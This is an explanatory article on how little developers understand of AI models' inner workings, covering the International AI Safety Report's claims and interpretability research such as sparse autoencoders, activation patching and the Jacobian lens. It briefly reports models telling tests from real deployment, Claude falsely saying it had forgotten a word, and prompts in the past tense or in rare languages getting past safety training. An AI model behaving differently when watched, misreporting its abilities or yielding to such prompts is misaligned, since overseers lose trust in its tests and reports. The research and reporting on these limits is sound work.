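# The interpretability deficit: how little developers understand of their AI models, and what that means for safety

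## What the International AI Safety Report claims, and how the argument runs

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Developers know how they train these models, because they choose the data, write the training software and run the computers. They can explain much less about what a finished model has learned, or why it gives one answer and not another. Interpretability research tries to close that gap by studying how models work internally and explaining the results in terms people can understand. Here, "interpretability deficit" refers to the claim that developers understand too little of their models' inner workings to assure safety. The International AI Safety Report is a prominent source of this claim, though it does not use the term.

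The Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributors. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. More than 100 experts worked on the February 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For its panel, 29 nations and the same three organisations each nominated a member, according to the publication notice, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The Report summarises existing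 research and recommends no policies. According to its disclaimers, it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government. It is therefore best read as wording that a large group with real disagreements could accept, not as Bengio's personal opinion.

### Why a trained model is opaque to its makers

Programmers decide what each part of conventional software does. Developers of general-purpose AI instead build a neural network, made of layers of simple units called neurons and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. An untrained network produces random output. A training algorithm compares that output with the training data, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Bengio's 2025 edition of the report describes the algorithm as adjusting billions of numbers millions of times until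 the output matches the data.

The weights then stay the same while people use the model. For each new input, the network computes a second set of numbers, the activations, layer by layer. A developer can print out any weight or activation but has no explanation of what it means. Nobody decided what a particular weight is for, and the training algorithm keeps no record of it, because its only criterion was whether the outputs matched. Many internal arrangements could meet that criterion, including some that rely on shortcuts, and knowing the training procedure does not reveal which one it produced. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model trained on enough nineteenth-century romantic English poetry to recognise new poems in the style and write more of them, without any line of code defining what makes a poem romantic.

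The International AI Safety Report 2025 says that understanding a general-purpose model is more like understanding "growing brains or biological cells" than aeroplanes or power plants. A biologist can grow cells reliably without being able to say how each part of them works, whereas an aircraft engineer starts from a blueprint. The report also contrasts these models with a web search engine, which is very complicated software too, but whose developers can explain what individual lines and files of code do and investigate why it found a particular result. This second comparison is more useful because it shows that size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since a search engine is also large but people wrote its parts for purposes they can state.

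Another difficulty is that networks store information in a distributed way. Each concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The 2025 edition cites a 1984 technical report by Geoffrey Hinton and a 2013 review that Bengio wrote with Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent. Suppose, for example, that a layer has two neurons and has to store three concepts. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are active together, the layer holds the sum of their coordinates.

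| Active concepts | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

B and C each move the second neuron when active alone, but when both are active the neuron is zero, just as it is when nothing is active. Someone watching only that neuron would see zero in four of the eight rows and could not tell those rows apart. No single neuron here can be interpreted on its own.

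Someone who knew the three directions would do much better. They could score each concept by multiplying its two coordinates by the two neuron readings and adding the results. When B and C are active, the readings are (−1, 0), which gives B and C scores of 0.5 each and A a score of −1, so the positive scores identify the right pair. The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once. If all three are active, the readings are (0, 0), and no calculation can recover the concepts from them. In a real model, a layer has thousands of neurons, and researchers don't start with a list of directions. They have to find the directions and then show that they found the right ones.

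### The argument, premise by premise

The Report never sets its argument out as a proof. Put in order, the pieces in the 2025 edition come to this:

1. A model's capabilities come from learning and not from design, so its developers do not begin with an account of how it works.
2. The tools for reading what a model has learned are unreliable.
3. Tests cover only a sample of the open-ended uses that a model will meet.
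4. (Implicit.) A guarantee of the form "System X will not do Y" requires either exhaustive tests or knowledge of the mechanism.
5. Therefore no such guarantee is available.

The claim that capabilities come from learning is hard to dispute, since it describes how developers make these models. The claim that the tools are unreliable is empirical, and the Report supports it with a list of studies. Whether the tools are reliable also depends on how much a person must be able to explain before the explanation counts. Bengio's 2024 interim report takes explaining a model to mean giving a human-understandable account of how it gets from inputs and objectives to outputs. It leaves open whether the account may consist of complex mathematics or must be in plain language, whether it must cover how training established the decision process, and whether it must include what the model would have done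 with a different input. A tool could meet a loose standard and fail a strict one, and some of the disagreement over interpretability probably comes from people applying different standards.

The report's argument about testing starts from the fact that users can type anything. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) notes that people speak thousands of languages, and that safety training can fail when a prompt is in a language that was scarce in the training data. It adds that putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around a model's safety training.

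If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The 2026 edition puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. If each user made one request a week, a failure rate just under that bound would mean almost 700,000 failures a week. The bound also holds only for prompts similar to those sampled, and attackers look for different ones.

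*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, makes a related argument about testing AI systems that can make long-term plans. As the 2025 edition of Bengio's Report summarises it, if such agents can tell test conditions from real ones, testing could hardly assure their safety, and perhaps could not do so at all. More tests would not help much, because the agent could behave well in all of them. There was some evidence for this worry by February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

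The argument depends on this unstated premise. Without it, poor understanding and incomplete testing are two separate shortcomings, and neither rules out a guarantee. The placement of one statement suggests that the report relies on the premise. Bengio's 2024 interim report puts the statement that computer scientists cannot guarantee that "System X will not do Y" under the breadth of uses, while Bengio's 2025 edition puts it under developers' lack of understanding. Each placement makes sense only if neither testing nor understanding can provide a guarantee.

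The premise is also open to challenge, and the Report describes a possible exception. Some researchers want to build systems in which a separate verifier checks every proposed action against a specification and a model of the world, and blocks the dangerous ones. If that worked, it could provide a guarantee about the whole system without exhaustive tests or an understanding of the network inside it. The 2025 edition notes that nobody has yet demonstrated practically useful guarantees of this kind for general-purpose AI. The premise looks sound for a model on its own, but it needs a separate argument when the model is part of a larger system.

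The Report concludes that guarantees are not possible yet, and it raises the stronger possibility that they will never be feasible for systems of this kind. Bengio's 2025 edition states the first claim flatly and adds that even approximate safety guarantees are out of reach for now. The Report is more cautious about the second, saying that modern systems "may be too complex to tractably make performance guarantees for" and that it is "unclear" whether interpreting their inner structures could ever provide a guarantee.

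The modest claim gives a reason to fund more interpretability research, while the stronger one would mean that even successful research might not produce guarantees. The stronger claim rests on the fact that models represent information in a distributed way, which seems insufficient to support it. In the two-neuron case, reading one neuron at a time failed, but someone who knew the directions could still read the information. Showing that guarantees are permanently out of reach would require an argument about scale, for instance that even a complete account of a model would be too long for anyone to check, and the passage contains no such argument.

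### How the wording changed from 2024 to 2026

All three versions say that developers cannot explain their models well, but they differ in their wording and in their accounts of interpretability tools.

| | Bengio, May 2024 (interim) | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main statement | Developers have "a highly limited understanding" of how models function internally | Developers "understand little about how their models operate internally" | "Model outputs cannot yet be reliably explained" |
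| Comparison | Brains or cells; models come without blueprints | Growing brains or cells; a search engine as contrast | Mature safety-critical industries with reliability thresholds |
| Interpretability tools | "can be misleading"; thorough understanding only of "toy" systems | Unreliable; "can be misleading" | Unreliable; "can be misleading if used incorrectly" |
| Guarantees | None of the form "System X will not do Y" | The same, and systems "may be too complex" | No "robust, quantifiable assurances" yet |

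The 2026 report softens the earlier wording most clearly by adding "if used incorrectly". The two earlier versions placed the fault in the technique, so even a careful researcher could be misled. The 2026 wording puts at least part of the fault on the user, which suggests that better training and standards might fix the problem. The same passage also omits an earlier sentence saying that the techniques can fail sanity checks and prove unhelpful in practice. The 2026 report says that researchers "often cannot trace" how an input leads to an output, whereas the 2025 report said that scientists had "only a minimal ability" to explain a model's decisions.

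Some of this softening probably reflects real progress. The January 2025 report had already dropped the remark about "toy" systems, and it could cite work by Anthropic that extracted recognisable concepts from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. But the softening is limited. The 2026 passage still calls the techniques unreliable and says they need major simplifying assumptions.

On guarantees, the change is mostly in vocabulary. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot provide even assurances. This is a stronger claim than saying they cannot provide guarantees, because an engineer can give a quantified assurance, such as a failure rate below a stated threshold, without guaranteeing that a failure will never happen. However, the passage leaves out the suggestion that models may be too complex for guarantees at all, and it says that new developments "may yield further insights".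 It also says that opacity makes it harder for regulators and companies to design oversight and safety tests, and harder to decide who is liable when a system causes harm.

The report's wording has changed, but its criticism that interpretability tools are of limited practical use remains. In May 2024, Bengio's interim report found that they did not consistently compete with simpler techniques on many tasks. The 2026 edition says in its list of safeguards that interpretability and verification tools allow higher-confidence assurances of safety, but that current methods depend on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice.

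## The studies cited to show that interpretability tools are unreliable

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report says that interpretability tools need major simplifying assumptions, that their results can mislead, and that the tools can fail sanity checks or prove unhelpful in practice. It cites nineteen works but describes none of the experiments, so readers have to check the papers to judge how strong the evidence is. Most of the cited works on language models date from 2023 and 2024 and show what researchers knew when the edition came out.

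### Sparse autoencoders and their simplifying assumptions

All five works cited for the simplifying assumptions concern one tool, the sparse autoencoder, and their authors were developing the tool themselves. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, someone who knew the three directions could read off the active concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions in a real model, without anyone having to name the concepts first. It works like this:

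1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the activations at one layer. Each token (a word or part of a word) yields a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder gives every entry i in a large dictionary a score, fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ). Negative results become zero, which switches the entry off.
3. A decoder has a direction dᵢ for each entry and rebuilds the activations from the entries that are on: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.
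4. Training adjusts w, c, d and b to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over tokens: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The rest is a penalty on the strength of the active entries, weighted by λ, which the researchers choose. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty for OpenAI's GPT-4. Its encoder keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the others to zero, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error.

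Suppose only concept B is active in the two-neuron layer, so the readings are (−0.5, 0.87). An encoder with the right directions would score B at 1 and both A and C at −0.5. The negative scores become zero, and the decoder returns 1 × B, which is exactly the original readings.

The training objective does not refer to meaning. People or other AI models propose a label for each entry afterwards, based on the text that switches it on. The method assumes that the model stores concepts as directions, that few of them are active at once, and that people will be able to understand a sparse description. Templeton and colleagues find the underlying theory useful but say that researchers have not tested it much. They also call the training objective only a proxy for interpretability, and say they have no principled way to tell whether they balanced accuracy and sparsity correctly.

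Their results were still an advance, because the same team's earlier work had covered only a single-layer model and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token. Many entries responded to a recognisable concept in several languages and even in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. The entries also affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers set an entry for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote a scam email that it would normally have refused to write.

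The same paper describes what its dictionaries miss. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they never switched on in a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. They estimated that finding a dedicated feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion live entries. A dictionary can still capture a concept that has no entry of its own, because several broader features can together pick it out, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City. Still, the researchers thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist.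 With existing methods, extracting the full set from every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude took.

Gao and colleagues tested how much the missing part affects the model's predictions. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on the activations from one layer of GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activations. GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Prediction improves slowly as computing power grows, so this doesn't mean GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities, but the reconstruction clearly left out things that GPT-4 uses.

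An older metric gives the same autoencoder a score of 98.2%. It compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. Zeroing a whole layer is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison, so anyone who saw only the 98.2% would badly overestimate how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder captured.

Better engineering reduced some of these faults. Gao and colleagues cut the share of dead entries to 7%, and most of their quality measures improved as the dictionaries grew. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and that many of the entries for GPT-4 did not yet correspond to a single concept.

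These papers clearly support the complaint about simplifying assumptions, because they list their own assumptions. They give weaker support for the word "unreliable", which the 2025 edition uses when citing the same papers. They mostly report incompleteness, and a dictionary of a model's concepts could lack half of them and still be right about the ones it contains.

### Features that stay silent when they should not

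*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of unreliability, because it reports errors in entries that looked sound. The task was to identify the first letter of a word, so the right answers were known. Chanin and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for it. One entry seemed to mean "starts with S". It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of S-words it catches. It switched on for most of the S-words they tried but stayed off for "short".

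The model did contain the information that "short" starts with S. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could detect it, and the model could spell the word. A different entry carried the information. This entry responded to the word "short" and included a small part of the "starts with S" direction. That part was about a fifth as large as in the main entry, but the "short" entry switched on about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers switched off the "short" entry, the model's preference for the letter S dropped sharply. Switching it off had no significant effect if they had already removed the "starts with S" direction from it.

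Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and attribute it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present on the word "short". Two separate entries reconstruct the activations perfectly with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry that points along the sum of the two directions does the same with a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged entry, and the general "starts with S" entry stays off.

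They confirmed the cause in an artificial setting with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another. Absorption should be common in real models, since many concepts are special cases of broader ones. It occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not remove it.

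The experiments used small models and a spelling task, so they don't show how often absorption affects concepts that matter for safety. But the mechanism doesn't depend on spelling. If a developer watched an entry labelled "deception" and it stayed off, a narrower entry for one kind of deception might have absorbed the signal. The results are encouraging about probes, which did better than every autoencoder on the task. Since probes could read the information from the model, the fault seems to be specific to autoencoders.

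Labels can also mislead, because an explanation can be too broad and still fit every example a researcher happens to look at. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a feature responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an automated test gave a high score to an explanation covering every use of "stop".

### Interventions that open a new pathway

Correlation is a weak guide to how a model works, so researchers often intervene. In activation patching, they run a model on one input, save some activations, and paste them in while the model processes another input. If the output changes as predicted, they infer that the pasted activations carry the relevant information. Researchers can also paste only the value along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed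 how the inference can fail when they patch a single direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero in normal use. A researcher runs the network on input 1, which gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), then pastes in the value from input 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would normally give for input 5, so the researcher appears to have found where it stores the input, although the intervention never changed the third unit.

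Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Each test sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after a phrase like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model identifies the position of the repeated name and uses it to avoid that name. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model rate the wrong name as more likely. They did this in a layer of neurons that the earlier research had found to play almost no part in this task, and in the residual stream, the running total that the model's layers read from and add to.

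| What the researchers pasted in | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole neuron layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer, found by search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
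| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Pasting in the whole neuron layer slightly strengthened the right answer, so the layer did not seem to carry the position. One direction inside the layer did appear to carry it, but most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed a component of the direction that has no influence of its own. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, so the paper does not reject the technique but recommends checking its results against other evidence about the mechanism.

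Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the finding in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to the third unit of the copying network, which does carry the signal, and its effect shrank by 80%, so a correct explanation can fail the test. They also read the 4.2% in the table as a failure to find anything, and said they routinely see much higher rates in their own work, such as about 85% in one study. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so a shift of nearly half matters even when it rarely changes the answer. They granted that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but thought it implausible that such pairs would exist in as many layers as their results implied.

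The reply is a stronger objection to the test than to the warning. Whatever the effect is called, a changed output is not enough to show that a model normally uses the direction in question. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version that the 2025 edition cites, so the two sides did not disagree by much.

### Failed checks and disappointing uses

The complaint about sanity checks goes back to work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely. Some popular kinds barely changed, so they cannot have depended much on the training. They had looked convincing because they traced the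 outlines of objects. Other kinds passed the test. The experiment is still a useful lesson in how to test such tools, but it provides little evidence about the ones researchers now use on language models.

Peter Hase and colleagues asked in 2023 whether finding a fact in a language model helps anyone to change it. Researchers had used a form of activation patching to locate facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, then rewritten them with a small change to the weights at one layer. According to Makelov and colleagues' summary of the finding, such edits work whether or not the changed weights contain the fact. They suggest that the edit can open a dormant pathway, as in the copying network. Edits often succeeded in these studies, but a successful edit did not confirm where the fact was, and the fact's location did not show an engineer where to edit.

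The 2025 edition relies on Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up to the dictionary-learning work on Claude 3 Sonnet, for evidence on practical usefulness. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and political views, steered the model by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to its activations, and gave it multiple-choice tests. The multiples ranged from −20 to 20. The model kept most of its general knowledge between −5 and 5, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range, and the model could become unusable at the extremes.

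Within the useful range, some features did what their labels suggested. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also raised anti-immigration answers by about 22%, whereas a feature specifically about immigration raised them by only 4%. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Anthropic explains that the labels describe the text that switches a feature on, and that a feature need not have a matching effect on what the model writes.

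The study also found that two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of one test, and the second did so without lowering accuracy. But a preliminary comparison found that changing the prompt was about as precise as steering. The evidence for and against steering is thin, since the study tested only 29 features out of millions and sampled only ten answers per question. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar side effects in a different model, Phi-3 Mini. Steering it towards refusing harmful requests made it refuse more harmless ones too, and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

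The 2025 edition says that interpretability tools have not proven useful and reliable for editing behaviour by modifying a model's weights. The Anthropic study it cites is an imperfect fit for that claim, because Anthropic changed the model's activations, not its weights. The study still supports the general point, since both methods need a feature to have predictable effects.

### Later evidence, and how well the citations hold up

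The most damaging later result came from a Google DeepMind team that had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and had built the ones Chanin and colleagues tested. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes, which take less compute, on the practical safety task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, particularly when the prompts were unlike those in the training data.

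Autoencoders may still have one advantage over probes. They can turn up something unexpected, whereas to train a probe, a researcher must know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, it replied that it had, though it cannot do this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer, which they say they might not have predicted. When they turned that feature up, Claude revealed the word and wrote that it could not forget it.

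By November 2026 these faults had become standard material. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, covers dead features, duplicated features, absorption and splitting. It also covers instability across seeds, where two training runs with different random starting points can produce different dictionaries, and the theoretical problem of identifiability, which is whether the data determine a single correct dictionary. If two equally good runs produce different concepts for the same model, adding entries to the dictionary will not settle which run is right. Bengio is a senior adviser on the survey, so it is not fully independent of the Report.

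The nineteen citations give uneven support to a claim about today's language models. Besides the image studies, the list includes two works that are not experiments on language models: an article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford on the limits of transparency as a route to accountability, and a World Privacy Forum review of AI governance tools. Most of the relevant experiments used small models, and several of the papers report progress as well as problems.

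Even so, the better studies support the premise the Report's argument depends on. To guarantee that a system will not do something dangerous, a developer would have to show that it has no mechanism for doing it. Incomplete dictionaries and absorbed features both give false reassurance, because a feature can be missing from the dictionary or fail to activate while the model still uses the concept. The evidence is a much weaker objection to using a tool to suggest where to look and then confirming what it finds with other tests.

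## How much of a model's workings can be explained in 2026

Researchers have tools other than sparse autoencoders, so the faults of that method do not settle how much they can explain. Some now doubt that sparse autoencoders were ever needed. By late 2026, a few researchers thought that the parts of a network were far easier to read than the field had believed. Others used partial tools to investigate particular behaviours, and two leading teams had stopped treating a full account of a model as their main goal. These views conflict less than they seem to, partly because the percentages people quote measure different things.

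### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Nick Cammarata makes the optimistic case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), a long informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata studied neurons at OpenAI and spent years doubting that anyone would understand them in detail. He calls his new view a working hypothesis.

According to the older explanation, superposition, a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones, as the two-neuron layer did with its three concepts. The most famous evidence was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If such pairings are arbitrary, knowing one concept a neuron responds to reveals nothing about the others, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network.

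Cammarata now thinks the field misread this evidence. He argues that the neuron was detecting a V shape shared by cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarised MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. He also retracts an example he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a network seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published case. He thinks most of the remaining oddities come from neurons that start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

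His best evidence is a retraining experiment. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that designers had since introduced for other reasons, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of space caused the mixing, the small versions should have combined unrelated concepts. Instead they had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence that superposition doesn't explain the mixing in InceptionV1, but it concerns only one image model.

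For language models, Cammarata relies on a comparison over time. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. His more recent figures are for neuron "poles": a neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each direction is a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the numbers depend on where one sets the thresholds. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job is a matter of judgement.

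Cammarata hopes that AI agents can do much of the reading if neurons are readable. He wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly and to test their explanations with experiments run "at agentic scale". In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use agents to write descriptions of neurons, then check whether the descriptions predict how the neurons fire. They also found that weak activations matter little, since removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes this result but regrets that nobody knows whether the techniques work on commercial models whose architectures are secret.

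Goodfire has a commercial stake in these claims, so evidence from outside the company is useful. It held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, during which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker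 claim than Cammarata's, since it allows a neuron to do unrelated jobs in different texts, provided it does one at a time.

Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on safety tasks. Steering models through their neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

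*Media Monitor* reports that three other researchers were less impressed by the essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside top models, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

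The 90% and 0.01% figures could both be roughly right, because they count different things. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles in one model that seem to have one main job. Hilton's 0.01% is a share of everything that goes on inside the leading models. Nobody has an agreed unit for that, so his figure is better read as a judgement of how much work remains than as a measurement. Suppose a model has a million neurons and researchers have labelled 900,000 of them correctly. The million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and nobody could tell from the labels alone which pairs work together or what they achieve. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that combinations of neurons matter, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. Cammarata accepts that the role of combinations is an open question.

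Cammarata attributes the rise from 1.7% to 90% to better tools and newer models, but the standard also changed. The first figure was based on a score on the 2023 project's measure, and the second on whether a neuron has one main job. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the rise comes from networks that are easier to read. The essay and related studies have still weakened one common reason for pessimism, the belief that neurons combine concepts arbitrarily.

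### Explaining particular behaviours: from circuit tracing to the Jacobian lens

Many researchers pick a behaviour and look for its cause instead of trying to label every part of the model. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, did this one prompt at a time. Researchers replaced the model's neurons with more readable features, then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The work took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

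The Jacobian lens is much quicker but gives a less complete picture. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic publicized in July 2026. For any point in a model's processing, the lens lists words that the model is disposed to output, immediately or later.

It works on the residual stream, the model's running total. Call its value at layer ℓ and position t in the text h(ℓ, t). A small change to these numbers alters the numbers at the final layer, from which the model chooses its next word. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the rate at which one final number changes as one of the earlier numbers changes. The researchers compute it for many positions and average the results:

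J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts separates the model's general tendency to output a word from the effects of any single prompt. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's own last step, which turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication and so assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. That works reasonably well near the end of a model but gets worse in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens can read earlier layers than the logit lens can, although its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

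In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model wrote only the sentence. The lens showed words for a subject more often when the researchers told a model to ignore the subject than when they gave no instruction, and most often when they told the model to concentrate on it.

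Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, and the researchers call the patterns that a few of these directions (usually no more than 25) can form together the "J-space". The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer, but Gurnee and colleagues argue that it has a special role. They compare it to the "global workspace" of a theory in neuroscience, in which many separate brain processes share a small amount of information that a person can report and reason with. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who discussed the work with Anthropic, describes several close similarities between the two.

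To test whether these directions affect what a model says, the researchers swap one concept for another. Suppose an activation has three numbers, (3, 0, 5), and the directions for "soccer" and "rugby" are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation contains 3 units of soccer, no rugby, and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). The swap replaces the 3 units of soccer with 3 units of rugby and keeps the remainder, which gives (1.8, 2.4, 5). When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, it answered "Soccer", but after this kind of swap it answered "Rugby".

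They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They recorded the model's full representation of a concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to equal strength, and counted how often the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new concept reached the top five |
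|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space (6–7% of its variance) | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space (about 93%) | 5% |

The last 5% vanished when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

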